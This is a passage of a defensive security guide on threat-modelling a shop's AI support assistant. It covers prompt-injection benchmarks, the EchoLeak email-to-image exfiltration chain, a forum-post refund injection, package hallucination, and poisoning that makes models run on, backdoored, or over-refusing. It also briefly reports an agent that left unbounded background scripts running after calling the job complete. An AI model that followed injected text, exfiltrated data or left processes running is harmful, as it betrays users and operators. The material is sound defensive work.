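Developers now publish attack success rates, and the most comparable ones come from a shared benchmark. Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions to attack leading models, built the benchmark with partners from attacks that had worked against several models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describe one of the competitions. The version of the benchmark that Anthropic reports has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks designed to leak private data, destroy files, take over systems or move money.

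On this benchmark, an attacker succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 with probability 0.1 percent in one attempt, 0.7 percent within ten and 1.0 percent within fifteen. The figures for Claude Opus 5 were 0.4, 3.6 and 4.8 percent. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate after fifteen attempts, at 9.2 percent, and most were between 24 and 53 percent. Fable 5.2 has since replaced Fable 5.1, and other companies have also released newer models.

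Tests with fixed attacks greatly understate how often attackers who adapt succeed. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) found that injections succeeded on 0.49 to 4 percent of tasks as first written, but on 31 to 95 percent once an attacker could revise them. Anthropic therefore also reports tests against stronger attackers. In the coding and computer-use tests, Gray Swan's automated attacker had practised on the test scenarios and got 200 attempts at each. The browser test allowed ten attempts per scenario, using attacks that people had developed against an older model. The table gives the results for Fable 5.1.

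| Test | Successful attempts, no injection safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken at least once, without and with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 and 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 and 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer screen | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 and 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 2.64% | 0% | 10 and 0 of 110 |

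In the first three rows, the safeguards are probes, which inspect the results of tool calls for injected instructions before the model acts on them. The browsing row adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic considers the attacker in the coding tests unrealistically strong, because real attackers usually can't rehearse on the target, and they risk detection with every attempt. But a shop's public chat box allows more rehearsal than most systems, since anyone can open an account and test attacks.

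Most of the successful coding attacks were against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers in place of Fable 5.1 when Anthropic's separate classifiers detect a request about a risky subject such as hacking. The stronger attacker succeeded only through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly led to a success. The comparison is not quite fair, because the classifiers may send the most dangerous requests to the older model. Even so, a team should find out which model answers in each situation and put all of them on the map, since an attacker could wait for a busy time if that is when the shop switches to a cheaper model.

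GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 percent of direct injection attacks but 97.13 percent of indirect ones, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. About 1 in 35 indirect attacks, which arrive in text from outside, therefore succeeded. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar gap in OpenAI's previous generation. These figures come from OpenAI's own tests, so they can't be compared with Gray Swan's.

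Published rates also change quickly. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, while attacks through a computer screen succeeded on the first attempt 17.8 percent of the time. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 with practised attackers, the screen was safer than the coding environment. The Decoder's account of Opus 5's launch put the attack success rate after fifteen attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark at 2.0 percent. The later system card put it at 4.8 percent, after the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks and the test set-up had changed. Rates also depend on how testers count successes. Across the models in *INFUSE* (2026), another benchmark of indirect injection, an AI judge counted 19.6 percent of attack runs as successful and an automatic check counted 15.4 percent.

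Each figure in the threat register therefore needs its model, test and date recorded beside it. None of these figures comes from tests of the shop's own fine-tuned model. Until the shop has tested that model, it is safer to plan around the range for most models on the Gray Swan benchmark than the 1 percent for Fable 5.1.

### Output sinks

Task PW.5.1 in NIST's SP 800-218A is to follow secure coding practices. In recommendation R2, Booth and colleagues advise developers to log, analyse and validate all inputs and outputs in the context of the model, and to sanitise or drop any that have problems. R3 is to encode inputs and outputs to prevent unauthorised code from running. Encoding means rewriting text so that whatever receives it treats it as plain characters. This works for a browser, which follows fixed rules about which characters begin a command, but it can't protect the model, which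 can read a sentence as a request however it is written. Encoding also does little for a refund tool, whose job is to act on the model's output, so the shop has to rely on R2's validation there.

For the ticket screen, encoding turns the angle brackets that mark web-page code into characters that the browser displays instead of treating as code. The developers should encode the text when it is displayed, because the same text may need different treatment in an email or a spreadsheet. If the shop wants the assistant to produce bold type and lists, the screen can allow only those kinds of formatting and discard the rest. The logs that R2 calls for need the same care, since staff read them in a browser too.

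The danger from images is harder to spot because they involve no code. Many chat programs automatically fetch and display images linked in formatted text. An injected instruction can make the model write an image link to the attacker's server with private data in the address. When the browser fetches the image, the address and the data in it appear in the attacker's server log. The safest rule is to load no outside images in model output. A list of permitted sites is more convenient but relies on none of those sites forwarding requests elsewhere.

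A shell is a program that runs typed commands, so passing it text from a model lets anyone who influenced that text run commands of their own. If an assistant must run commands, developers can let it choose from a short list and supply the arguments separately, and run the commands on an isolated machine with no passwords or network access. A terminal, the window that displays a command's results, can also respond to invisible control codes that hide a line or change what the user believes she is approving. Developers can prevent this with almost no effort by stripping every non-printing character except line breaks and tabs.

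The separate channel protects the clinic's booking site because a programmer wrote the database query and the patient supplied only a name. If a model writes the whole query, there is no trusted part to keep separate. The shop's order lookup should therefore use queries that its programmers have written, with the model supplying only an order number. An assistant for the shop's analysts, who ask open-ended questions, might have to write its own queries. It should then use a read-only database account limited to the tables the analyst may see, with a time limit on each query.

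Services that receive tool calls need to check them, because a fraudulent refund request is as well formed as a legitimate one. The refund service must base its checks on information that the model did not supply.

### Generated code and invented packages

When the shop's developers use a coding assistant, its output goes into a product that may run for years. In 2025 Veracode, a company that tests software security, gave more than 100 models 80 programming tasks and found a known type of flaw in 45 percent of the results. Today's models are better programmers, so that figure may be out of date. But an assistant that reads web pages and other people's code can also follow instructions that an attacker has injected there, so a flaw may be deliberate. Booth and colleagues say all code needs evaluating before use, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The shop can also prevent the assistant from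 approving its own changes.

Most programs use packages, ready-made components that a developer installs by name from a public registry. Models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker who learns which names a model tends to invent can publish malicious code under one of them, and the next developer who follows the suggestion installs it. The code often runs during installation, before anyone has looked at it.

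In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) measured how often models recommend software packages that do not exist. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript, and about 19.7 percent of the recommended packages were invented. The average was at least 5.2 percent for commercial models and 21.7 percent for open ones. The models invented more than 205,000 different names. The researchers also took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten times. In 43 percent of cases the same name came back every time, which lets an attacker predict it. In a separate test, Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security registered an empty package under a name that models kept inventing, and it received more than 30,000 downloads in three months.

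The models in the study date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are out of date and newer models probably invent fewer names. The threat remains as long as some invented names recur, because an attacker can register one for free. Checking that a package exists offers no protection once the attacker has registered it. The shop can instead have its developers install only from an internal copy of the registry, to which a colleague adds new packages after checking their age, authors and source code. This would delay each new package by perhaps a day. Support assistants create a similar risk when they invent web addresses. If the shop's assistant made up an address for a courier's tracking page, a fraudster could buy it and collect customers' card details. The assistant should take links only from a list that the shop maintains.

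### EchoLeak: from an email to a data leak

In June 2025 Microsoft disclosed a critical flaw (CVE-2025-32711) in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails, documents and chats. Researchers at Aim Security had found the flaw and named it EchoLeak. An attacker needed only an employee's email address, and the employee did not have to click on anything.

The attack began with an ordinary-looking email. Its instructions were worded as if for the human recipient and never mentioned Copilot, so Microsoft's injection filter let them through. When the employee later asked Copilot a question on a related subject, Copilot searched the company's data, found the email and placed it in the model's input beside confidential documents. The model followed the email's instructions, picked out sensitive material and wrote it into the web address of an image.

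Copilot had two further defences at the output. It removed links to outside sites, but it didn't recognise one less common way of writing them. The browser also loaded images only from a list of approved sites, but the researchers found that the list included a Microsoft service that would fetch an address on someone else's behalf. The browser asked the Microsoft service for the image, and the service passed the request, with the stolen data in it, to the attacker's server.

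Microsoft corrected the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers. Three controls had failed, each for a narrow reason that developers could fix. The broader problem was that Copilot could read a stranger's message and the company's secrets in the same input, then produce something the browser would fetch. Removing any one of these three abilities would have kept the data inside the company. Blocking outside images would probably have been the least disruptive change, since few people need Copilot to display pictures from other websites. Keeping outsiders' emails away from confidential documents would have protected more, but answering questions across both is a large part of why customers buy Copilot.

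### From a forum post to a refund

The shop's assistant has a similar combination of abilities, since it reads text from strangers and can pay out money. Suppose the refund service checks only that each refund is $50 or less. An attacker buys a $400 jacket, then writes a forum post about a common delivery problem, with an instruction telling any assistant that reads it to refund her order. As before, the search returns the post in 5 percent of conversations, or 1,000 a day. If the model follows the instruction 1 percent of the time, it requests ten refunds a day in other people's conversations. Eight $50 refunds cover the price of the jacket, so the attacker has her money back within a day.

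The team can trace the path step by step and look for a control at each point.

| Step | Control that could break the path | Cost to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker registers and writes the post | Keep posts from new accounts out of the search index for a week | Useful new posts arrive late |
| The search gives the post to the model | Search the help pages first, and the forum only if they have no answer | Some weaker answers |
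| The model follows the post | A filter, and a model that resists injection | Some good posts lost, and no guarantee |
| The model requests a refund | Separate untrusted text from actions: after the model reads forum text, it can only propose a refund, and the customer has to confirm it | One extra click |
| The refund service receives the request | Least privilege: pay only on orders that belong to the logged-in customer, whatever order number the model gives | Almost nothing |
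| The money leaves | Staff approval for refunds that no return or courier record supports | Staff time and slower refunds |

The most valuable control is the ownership check in the fifth row, because it works however persuasive the post is. The service must take the customer's identity from the login session, not from the model's request. The attacker's order number is then useless in anyone else's conversation. This check and the limits on amount and frequency from the mapping stage make up the validation that R2 requires. Encoding under R3 applies to any reason the model gives for the refund, because accounts staff will read it in a browser.

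The ownership check doesn't stop the attacker from using her own account. She can ask the question that brings up her post, get the assistant to offer her a refund and confirm it. The order is hers and the amount is within the limit, but she has no valid reason for a refund. The service therefore has to look for a reason in records she didn't write, such as the warehouse's scan of a returned parcel or the courier's report of a lost one, and not in the delivery note she typed.

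Some honest claims have no such record, for example when a lamp arrives broken and isn't worth sending back. Staff should decide those, in line with NIST's advice in PW.1.1 to keep a person involved in significant security decisions. If the shop pays 400 refunds a day and a review takes two minutes, reviewing all of them would take over 13 hours. If records support 340 of them, staff can review the other 60 in two hours. Staff also review more carefully when they have fewer reviews to do. Huang and colleagues warn of approval fatigue, the habit of clicking "approve" without reading, and found approval windows in which users had to scroll sideways to see everything the tool would receive. The shop's screen should show the order, the amount, the customer's refund history and any forum text the model read, all without scrolling.

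### Limiting the damage or training the model

The shop can try to make the model less likely to follow hostile text, or it can limit what happens when the model does follow it. The gap on the Gray Swan benchmark between 1 percent and the 24 to 53 percent of most other models suggests that training has achieved a lot. Training protects every sink at once, including ones the team forgot to map, and customers lose no features. But the protection is statistical, and the team has to remeasure it for every new model. Claude Sonnet 5 was much more resistant than the larger Opus 5 in both coding tests with safeguards switched off, so the most capable model a company can buy may not be the safest. A model that has learned to distrust instructions in documents may also refuse to help a customer follow the steps in a returns email.

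A small company like the shop can choose a resistant model but can't do much of this training itself, and its quarterly fine-tuning on tickets might weaken the base model's resistance. But its developers can restrict the refund service in a few days.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) took the restrictive approach much further with a system called CaMeL. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program of the steps needed to fulfil it. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and returns data. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a policy before every tool call. Hostile text can therefore change a piece of data but can't add a step. On AgentDojo, a collection of test tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks with this guarantee, compared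 with 84 percent for an undefended agent.

Those seven points understate the design's drawbacks in some jobs and overstate them in others. Someone has to write a policy for each tool, and the extra model calls take time and money. The design also works poorly when the right next step depends on what a document says, as it constantly does for a general office assistant. The shop's refunds follow the same few steps every time, so its developers could write those steps into ordinary code and get much of the protection with a simpler system.

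Restrictions on tools also do not protect the customer who reads the answer. In the *BrowseSafe++* tests, adaptive attackers got Claude Sonnet 5 to give an answer of their choosing in 41 percent of the tasks with that goal, but succeeded in only 8 percent of those that required changing something in an application. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 81 and 29 percent. If a forum post made the assistant quote a false returns period, the checks on the refund service would not catch it, because no tool would be involved.

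For that threat the shop does depend on the model's resistance, but it can reduce that dependence by having the assistant show the returns policy word for word from the help page. Customers would find those answers stiffer, and the assistant could no longer explain how the policy applies to an unusual order. The shop could accept those drawbacks for returns, payments and safety notices, where a wrong answer can cost money or hurt someone, and let the model write freely on subjects such as assembling a bookcase.

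## Denial of service and runaway cost

A conversation can harm the shop even if every answer is right and every refund is legitimate, because the computing can cost too much. An attacker usually has to flood an ordinary website with requests to take it down, since each page takes the server about the same small amount of work. With a language model, one valid request can take thousands of times as much work as another, so limiting the number of requests does little to limit the work. An attack that slows or stops the service is a denial of service, and one that leaves it running but makes the owner pay for the extra work is a denial of wallet.

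### What one request costs

A model reads and writes in tokens. To answer a customer, it may take several steps. In each step it reads its whole input and writes some output, which can be a reply, a tool call or reasoning that the customer never sees. The program around the model then runs the tool, adds the result to the input and calls the model again. The cost is

request cost = sum over steps of (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price + tool costs).

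We assume prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The shop runs its own model on rented servers and doesn't pay by the token, but these prices let us estimate what a hosted supplier would charge for the same work.

| Request | Steps | Input tokens per step | Output tokens per step | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 1 | 3,000 | 500 | $0.011 |
| Hostile request, no limits | 20 | 100,000 | 30,000 | $10.00 |
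| Hostile request, with limits | 5 | 8,000 | 2,000 | $0.18 |

The shop's 20,000 ordinary conversations a day together cost $220. The unlimited hostile request costs as much as about 900 of them, and 17 such requests would make the model write more than it does for all the shop's customers in a day. The tools add no cost here because the order lookup is the shop's own program. If each step also called a courier's service at 1 cent a call, the hostile request would cost another 20 cents.

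The damage from the same request depends on how the shop buys its computing. If the shop has a fixed number of servers, the extra work makes everyone wait. If it automatically rents more servers when busy, customers notice nothing but the bill grows. The threat register should record which would happen.

To compare attacks, a team can divide the victim's cost by the attacker's, a ratio called amplification. If a hostile request costs the victim $10 and the attacker 1 cent, including a share of the price of fake accounts, the amplification is $10 / $0.01 = 1,000. Researchers often publish similar-looking multiples that leave out what the attacker spent. These usually compare an attacked request with a normal one, or the tokens in a whole session with those in its first step. Such a multiple can also be large because the normal request was tiny, so the team should convert any published figure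 into dollars for its own system before worrying about it.

### Inputs that grow with every step

The simplest attack is to paste a very long text into the chat box. StackHawk's *Understanding and Protecting Against LLM10* describes a variation in which the attacker floods a service with inputs of widely varying lengths, because servers allocate memory according to length. A limit on input size prevents most of these attacks, as long as it applies to everything the model reads, including retrieved passages and tool results.

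Tool results are a bigger problem because they pile up. Most agents keep earlier results in the input so that the model can refer to them, and the model reads them all again at every step. If the first input has P tokens and each tool result adds T, then N steps read

N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T

tokens in total. With P = 3,000 and T = 5,000, 20 steps read about 1 million tokens and cost $2.02, while 40 steps read about 4 million and cost $8.04. Doubling the steps roughly quadruples the cost. Many suppliers charge less for input that the model has recently read, which lowers the bill but doesn't change its shape.

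Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, tested what a malicious tool could do with this. Their attacker controls only the text that one tool returns, as the courier would if the shop connected its assistant to the courier's tracking service. The tool returns a believable but padded result and suggests another call, such as fetching the next page. In 243 runs across six model families, one session read 14,293 times as many tokens as its first step did. The most expensive attack cost $3.40, compared with 2.5 cents for the most expensive harmless session. The models were mostly from 2024 and 2025, and their behaviour varied widely. One stopped within two turns every time under the simplest attack but kept going when the padding started small, so a team can't count on the model to stop on its own.

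Deleting old results would remove their cost, but the agent would also lose its memory of the task. On 12 tasks that needed earlier results, agents that deleted them succeeded only twice with each of two suppliers. Agents that replaced each result with a short summary of facts, written by ordinary code, succeeded 10 and 11 times. On other tasks, keeping the full text raised the average cost of a session by 21 to 36 percent. The shop could summarise the courier's replies in the same way, keeping only the parcel's status and date.

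*Beyond Max Tokens*, by Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), used a malicious tool server that raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times but still delivered the correct final result, so the user had no reason to complain. The attack also filled 35 to 74 percent of the memory in which the server running the model keeps its working data for conversations in progress. This matters to companies that run their own models, because other customers' conversations need the same memory.

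### Longer answers and hidden reasoning

Output costs more per token than input, so an attacker may prefer to make the model write long outputs. Sponge examples, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described in 2021, are inputs optimised to use as much computing time or energy as possible, for example through odd spellings. A person could often see that something was wrong with the text.

Simply asking a model for a very long answer does not reliably produce one. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, gave seven models 125 plain requests for output such as endless repetition, counting and long articles. The models refused or stopped early, and their answers averaged less than 2,000 tokens. Gao and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning, in which the models had seen only answers of limited length.

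Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, are a better target for attackers. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, planted a decoy puzzle in a web page or document that the model would read while answering someone else's question. The model solved the puzzle in its hidden reasoning and then answered the question correctly. The length of the reasoning grew 13-fold, 46-fold and 12-fold on three sets of questions. The researchers have since extended the attack to coding agents, where decoys in project files raised token use up to 17-fold, and to images, where the increase was at most 2.7-fold.

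The hardest decoy problems didn't use the most reasoning tokens. In an early comparison of three models, a Sudoku took 21,080 reasoning tokens on average, while a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923. Kumar and colleagues suspect that a model reasons longest when it can check each small step and go back to correct it. A Sudoku also contains little that a filter for harmful text would detect.

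For the shop, the obvious place for a decoy is a forum post. If the search returns the post in 5 percent of conversations, as in the refund example, and the decoy adds 10,000 reasoning tokens each time, that one post adds 10 cents to each of 1,000 conversations a day. The total is $100 a day, nearly half the normal cost of the whole service. Customers would get correct answers a little late. The same attack is more serious at a higher price. Kumar and colleagues quote $60 and $270 per million input and output tokens for GPT-5.5 Pro, at which the unlimited hostile request in the table would cost $282 instead of $10.

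The defences that Kumar and colleagues tried mostly failed or made the answers worse. An attacker can weave the puzzle into the useful part of a page, so that removing the puzzle also removes the useful text. A limit on reasoning is more dependable, but the team has to check what its output limit covers. Khan (2026) warns in *Token Budgets* that the ordinary output limit on some reasoning models doesn't bound the hidden reasoning, although the supplier charges for it. Those models need the supplier's separate setting for reasoning. The shop can count every token its own model generates, so its 2,000-token limit should include the reasoning.

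A model that reaches the limit before it finishes may return an empty or broken answer. If the shop's program treats that as an error and tries again, the retries can multiply the cost. The program should send the customer to a person instead.

### Loops with no attacker

Agents also run up costs by accident. Khan collected 63 confirmed overruns from the public issue trackers of 21 open-source projects between 2023 and 2026. The largest reported loss was about $2,150. The wider catalogue has 110 entries, including requests for missing spending controls, and the largest group is retry loops, with 27 entries. Two reviewers agreed only moderately on the grouping. Khan chose projects partly because they had such problems, so the catalogue can't be used to estimate how likely an overrun is, but it does show that the problem recurs in independently written software.

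Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops in which an agent could keep calling a model or tool without an effective limit. The scan flagged 74, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects, by reading the code. One of the loops was in a sample virtual assistant from NVIDIA. When the model returned an empty answer, the code added a message asking for a real one and called the model again, with no limit on retries, so the input grew with each attempt. The researchers did not establish how often any of these loops happens in use, and 47 projects is probably an undercount because the scan covers only certain patterns.

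Their review identifies limits that look adequate but aren't. A loop that ends only when the model outputs a completion signal has no limit, since the model may never output one. A limit on an inner loop doesn't limit the outer one. The shop could make this second mistake by allowing five steps per message while its website automatically resends a message after a timeout. With two resends, the worst case becomes 15 steps and 54 cents. Timeouts are also most common when the servers are overloaded, so resends could triple the work when the servers are least able to handle it. The shop should give each message an identifier and count all the steps taken for it, whichever program started them.

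An agent that can run commands can leave processes running after its conversation ends. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), testers asked an agent to monitor some files, and it started two background scripts with no stopping condition, then reported that the set-up was complete. The shop's support assistant can't run commands, but its developers' coding assistants can. A limit on the conversation wouldn't stop such scripts, so the machine needs a time limit on every process.

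### Poisoned stopping habits

Models learn when to stop from their training examples, so an attacker who can write those examples can change when a model stops. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's public service on ten examples, one of which had an extremely long, repetitive answer. Before the attack, requests for repetition produced about 490 tokens. Afterwards they produced 16,384, the most the service allowed. The attack cost less than $1, and the model's scores on ordinary questions did not change, so it would have passed a normal quality test.

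One example in ten is a far larger share than one ticket in 50,000, and Gao and colleagues did not test anything close to the shop's mixture, so the team shouldn't assume that a single ticket would be enough. But the team can easily find and check the longest replies in the fine-tuning set by sorting them by length. It should also confirm that every example ends with the marker that stops the model's output. Gao and colleagues found that someone who publishes a ready-made model can leave this marker out of training examples that contain a trigger, so that the model runs on only when the trigger appears. They also made backdoored agents repeat the same action endlessly.

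The program that runs a model can stop generating after 2,000 tokens, whatever the model has learned. An answer that would have run to 16,384 tokens and cost 16 cents then costs 2 cents. This limit protects against runaway cost better than any inspection of the training data.

### Filters that refuse honest customers

A service can also fail by refusing to answer. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) looked for harmless-looking text that a safety filter would wrongly block. Adding about 30 characters to other people's requests made the filter Llama Guard 3 reject more than 97 percent of them. In another test, fine-tuning a ChatGPT model on 20 poisoned examples made it refuse 78 percent of ordinary requests.

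The attacker needed a good deal of access. The researchers used the filter's public weights to find the 30 characters, and the attacker then had to get the text into a template on the user's own computer. In the shop, a forum post could be an easier way in. If the filter rejects the whole conversation whenever it flags a retrieved passage, one post that triggers it blocks 1,000 customers a day. The developers should have the filter check each passage separately and drop only those it flags. They should also keep the customer's message out of that decision, because a false alarm on a passage is not evidence about the person asking.

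This attack lowers the cost of running the service because refusals use very few tokens, so a team that monitors only spending could miss it.

### Stolen credentials and training capacity

A thief with the password or key to a model service can bypass the chat program's limits by sending requests directly, and may resell the access. The cloud account the shop uses to rent servers has a similar weakness. If someone stole a developer's login on a Friday evening and rented 50 machines at $20 an hour each, the bill after 60 hours would be $60,000. A quota in the cloud account, set slightly above what the shop needs, would stop most of this. Giving each program its own key also helps, because the shop can then cancel a stolen key without cutting off the other programs.

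The training servers need limits too. NIST's SP 800-218A covers them in task PO.5.1, on separating and protecting development environments. It rates the task High, and recommendation R1 under that task is to monitor, track and limit resource usage and rates for a model's users during development. R1 doesn't cover customers of the live service, so the shop has to design those limits itself.

In the shop, a colleague's forgotten experiment is the most likely cause of exhausted training capacity. An outsider could also use up capacity by filing long tickets. If an ordinary ticket has 1,000 tokens, the quarterly training set has 50 million, and 250 tickets of 100,000 tokens each would add 25 million more. A limit on ticket length prevents that. The shop should also reserve enough capacity for an emergency retraining, which is how it would recover from poisoned tickets. If an experiment occupies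 the servers for a week, then for that week either the poisoned model stays in use or the staff handle every conversation.

### Limits on tokens, steps and spending

OWASP's category began as model denial of service and has since widened to cover these problems. According to Invicti, the 2026 entry centres on cost asymmetry, in which an attacker spends almost nothing to trigger expensive work. Attackers can do this with crafted prompts, stolen credentials or manipulated workflows. The entry describes request limits alone as insufficient and recommends token-based cost controls, spending caps and automatic cut-offs for agents.

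The shop starts by limiting each request to five steps, with at most 8,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens per step. The program around the model must enforce these limits, as with the refund limit. They reduce the worst-case cost of a request from $10 to 18 cents. Some honest customers will hit them, such as someone who pastes in a long exchange with a courier. If this happened in 1 percent of conversations and each took an employee five minutes, staff would spend nearly 17 hours a day on them. The team should look at the lengths of past conversations before it chooses the numbers.

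The next control is a daily limit for each account, which works much better in money than in requests. Under a limit of 50 requests a day, 1,000 free accounts that each send 50 requests at 18 cents cost the shop $9,000 a day, about 40 times its normal bill. An allowance of 25 cents a day covers about 22 ordinary conversations and limits the same 1,000 accounts to $250 in total. Accounts without a completed order could get 5 cents, which is enough for four questions before buying something.

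The allowance also changes what the attack is worth. If an account costs 5 cents to open, 1,000 accounts cost $50, and $9,000 of damage on the first day gives an amplification (the ratio of damage to the attacker's spending) of 180. That ratio rises every day the accounts survive. If only accounts with a $20 order past the returns period get the full allowance, the attacker has to spend $20,000 to waste $250 a day, and the damage would take 80 days to match that spending.

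An attacker who opens 100,000 free accounts can still cost the shop $5,000 a day, at 5 cents per account, so the shop also needs a limit on total spending. OWASP's *Input threats*, part of its AI Exchange, recommends combining limits per user with an overall cap against attackers who spread their requests. But reaching the total limit is itself a denial of service. Suppose the shop had kept only the 50-request rule and set a total limit of $660 a day, three times its normal spending. The limit would save the shop more than $8,000, but the 1,000 accounts would reach it in under two hours, and about 18,000 customers would find the assistant closed for the rest of the day.

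Splitting the budget makes this much less likely. The shop could reserve $500 of the $660 for accounts with a completed order and leave $160 for everyone else. A flood of free accounts would then close the assistant only to new visitors, who could still search the help pages or write to staff. A shop that sells mostly to first-time buyers would lose more when new visitors are shut out, so it might reserve less.

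The total limit will also stop honest customers at some point. After a product recall, four times as many people might ask for help in one day, which would cost $880. Someone on duty needs the authority to raise the limit and a quick way to tell a recall from an attack. A recall increases the number of conversations but each still costs about 1 cent, whereas an attack raises the cost of each one towards the 18-cent maximum.

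Instead of stopping at the limit, a service can reduce its costs as it approaches it. Microsoft describes an open-source system for agents, called TokenOps, that does this. At about 80 percent of a task's budget, it switches to a cheaper model or tells the agent to answer from what it already has. It stops the task only as a last resort, because stopping a legitimate task causes the outage that the budget was meant to prevent. In 27 trials on scenarios that Microsoft chose, the average cost fell from 6.8 to 1.4 cents, and the share of tasks that finished within their budget rose from 67 to 96 percent. TokenOps doesn't check whether the answers are right, so a finished task may still have a wrong answer. The shop should also remove the refund tool whenever it switches to a cheaper model, because that model may be less resistant to prompt injection.

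Zhang, Xia and colleagues found a similar advantage in flexible budgets. On 24 long tasks, agents finished 13 with a fixed limit of 10 cents, and 22 when the program allowed more money only after verifying some progress. A fixed limit is probably good enough for the shop's assistant, which rarely handles long tasks, but the analysts' assistant would benefit from a flexible one.

A program that checks spending only after each step can exceed its budget by the cost of that step, so it is better to reserve the most the next step could cost before starting it. Agents working under one budget must also share one record of spending. Microsoft first gave each of two agents its own counter for a task with a $2 budget, and together they could have spent $4 while every check passed. A shared counter still fails if two agents read it at the same moment and both see enough money left. In Khan's tests,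 a counter without protection against this allowed overspending in all 30 runs, and a properly locked one never did.

### What to monitor

This attack is hard to see in the average cost of a conversation, because one $10 conversation among 20,000 ordinary ones raises the average only from 1.1 to 1.15 cents. The team should look at the most expensive conversations each day and at the total for each account.

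It should also add up costs by retrieved passage. The customers who receive the forum post with the decoy puzzle come from many accounts and have done nothing unusual, but their conversations all contain the post. The ratio of hidden reasoning to visible answer is another good signal, since a decoy increases the reasoning without lengthening the answer.

A rising share of refusals could mean that someone has found text that triggers the filter. An agent that repeats the same tool call with the same arguments is usually stuck in a loop. Waiting times and server memory use show whether customers are already affected. Comparing hourly spending with the same hour a week earlier helps to catch a stolen key.

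Zhang, Xia and colleagues also tested an automatic alarm for inputs that grow unusually fast from one step to the next. It wrongly stopped 2 of 1,050 harmless runs. At that rate it would interrupt about 38 of the shop's conversations a day, which is tolerable if the customer then reaches a person. Few tools have such safeguards. Of the 3,830 public code repositories for the Model Context Protocol that the researchers searched, only 71 visibly contained any of the four kinds they looked for.

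### Load-testing the worst case

Ordinary load tests send many typical requests, but the shop should also test requests that reach every limit at once, because these determine how many servers it needs. Suppose the model writes 50 tokens a second for each conversation. An ordinary answer of 500 tokens takes 10 seconds, and with 20,000 conversations spread evenly over a day, about 2 are in progress at any moment. For a request that uses all five steps, the model writes 10,000 tokens, which takes 200 seconds. If 1,000 accounts each send 50 of those a day, about 116 are in progress at any moment. A service that can handle 20 conversations at once would be full even though every request stayed within its limits. The shop also needs a limit on simultaneous requests, with a separate queue for established customers.

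The tests should run on a copy of the service with its own budget, and the team should warn its server provider. The tests don't require hostile prompts. Many programs that run models have a setting that ignores the stop marker, so every answer reaches its maximum length. A fake tool that always reports more results will keep an agent running. Microsoft tested TokenOps similarly, using a search tool that returned garbled text to keep the agent searching.

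| Test | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Send a request that reaches every limit | It stops after five steps, and the measured cost is close to 18 cents |
| Make the website time out and resend the message | All attempts together still stop after five steps |
| Run 116 maximum-length requests alongside ordinary ones | Established customers wait only slightly longer than usual |
| Have two agents spend from one budget at the same moment | Their combined spending stays within it |
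| Use up the budget for new accounts | New visitors see the help pages, and established customers notice nothing |
| Use up the total budget at a weekend | The person on duty gets the alert and can raise the limit |

The weekend test is the easiest to skip and the most likely to fail, because it requires a current phone number and someone who has the password. If the measured cost in the first test is well above 18 cents, the most likely cause is work that doesn't count toward the limits, such as hidden reasoning, a second model that serves the search, or retries inside a software library.

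## Rating the threats and choosing what to do about them

The shop now has more possible controls than its developers can build in one quarter, so it has to decide which threats to address first. Teams usually rate each threat by how likely it is and how much harm it would do. The common rating methods were developed for ordinary software, and each can mislead a team about an AI system.

### Likelihood and impact in a matrix

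NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012) provides a matrix for rating risk. The team rates a threat's likelihood and impact on a five-level scale from very low to very high, then looks up the risk. A threat with low likelihood is a moderate risk if its impact is very high, but a low risk if its impact is high. The guide bases the likelihood of accidents on past frequency, and the likelihood of attacks on what attackers want, what they can do and whom they target. The method for attacks helps with poisoning, because few companies have any record of a poisoned model.

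*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) adapts this approach to AI and uses numbers instead of words. It multiplies a likelihood from 1 to 5 by an impact from 1 to 5, and rates a score of 20 or more as critical and 5 or less as low. Attacks that take less skill and equipment get a higher likelihood, so poisoning a model's weights gets 1 and typing a hostile prompt gets 5. Poisoned weights can therefore never score more than 5, so they always rate as low, even if the result is catastrophic. A likelihood of 1 would be far too low for the shop's tickets, since anyone with an account can write a ticket.

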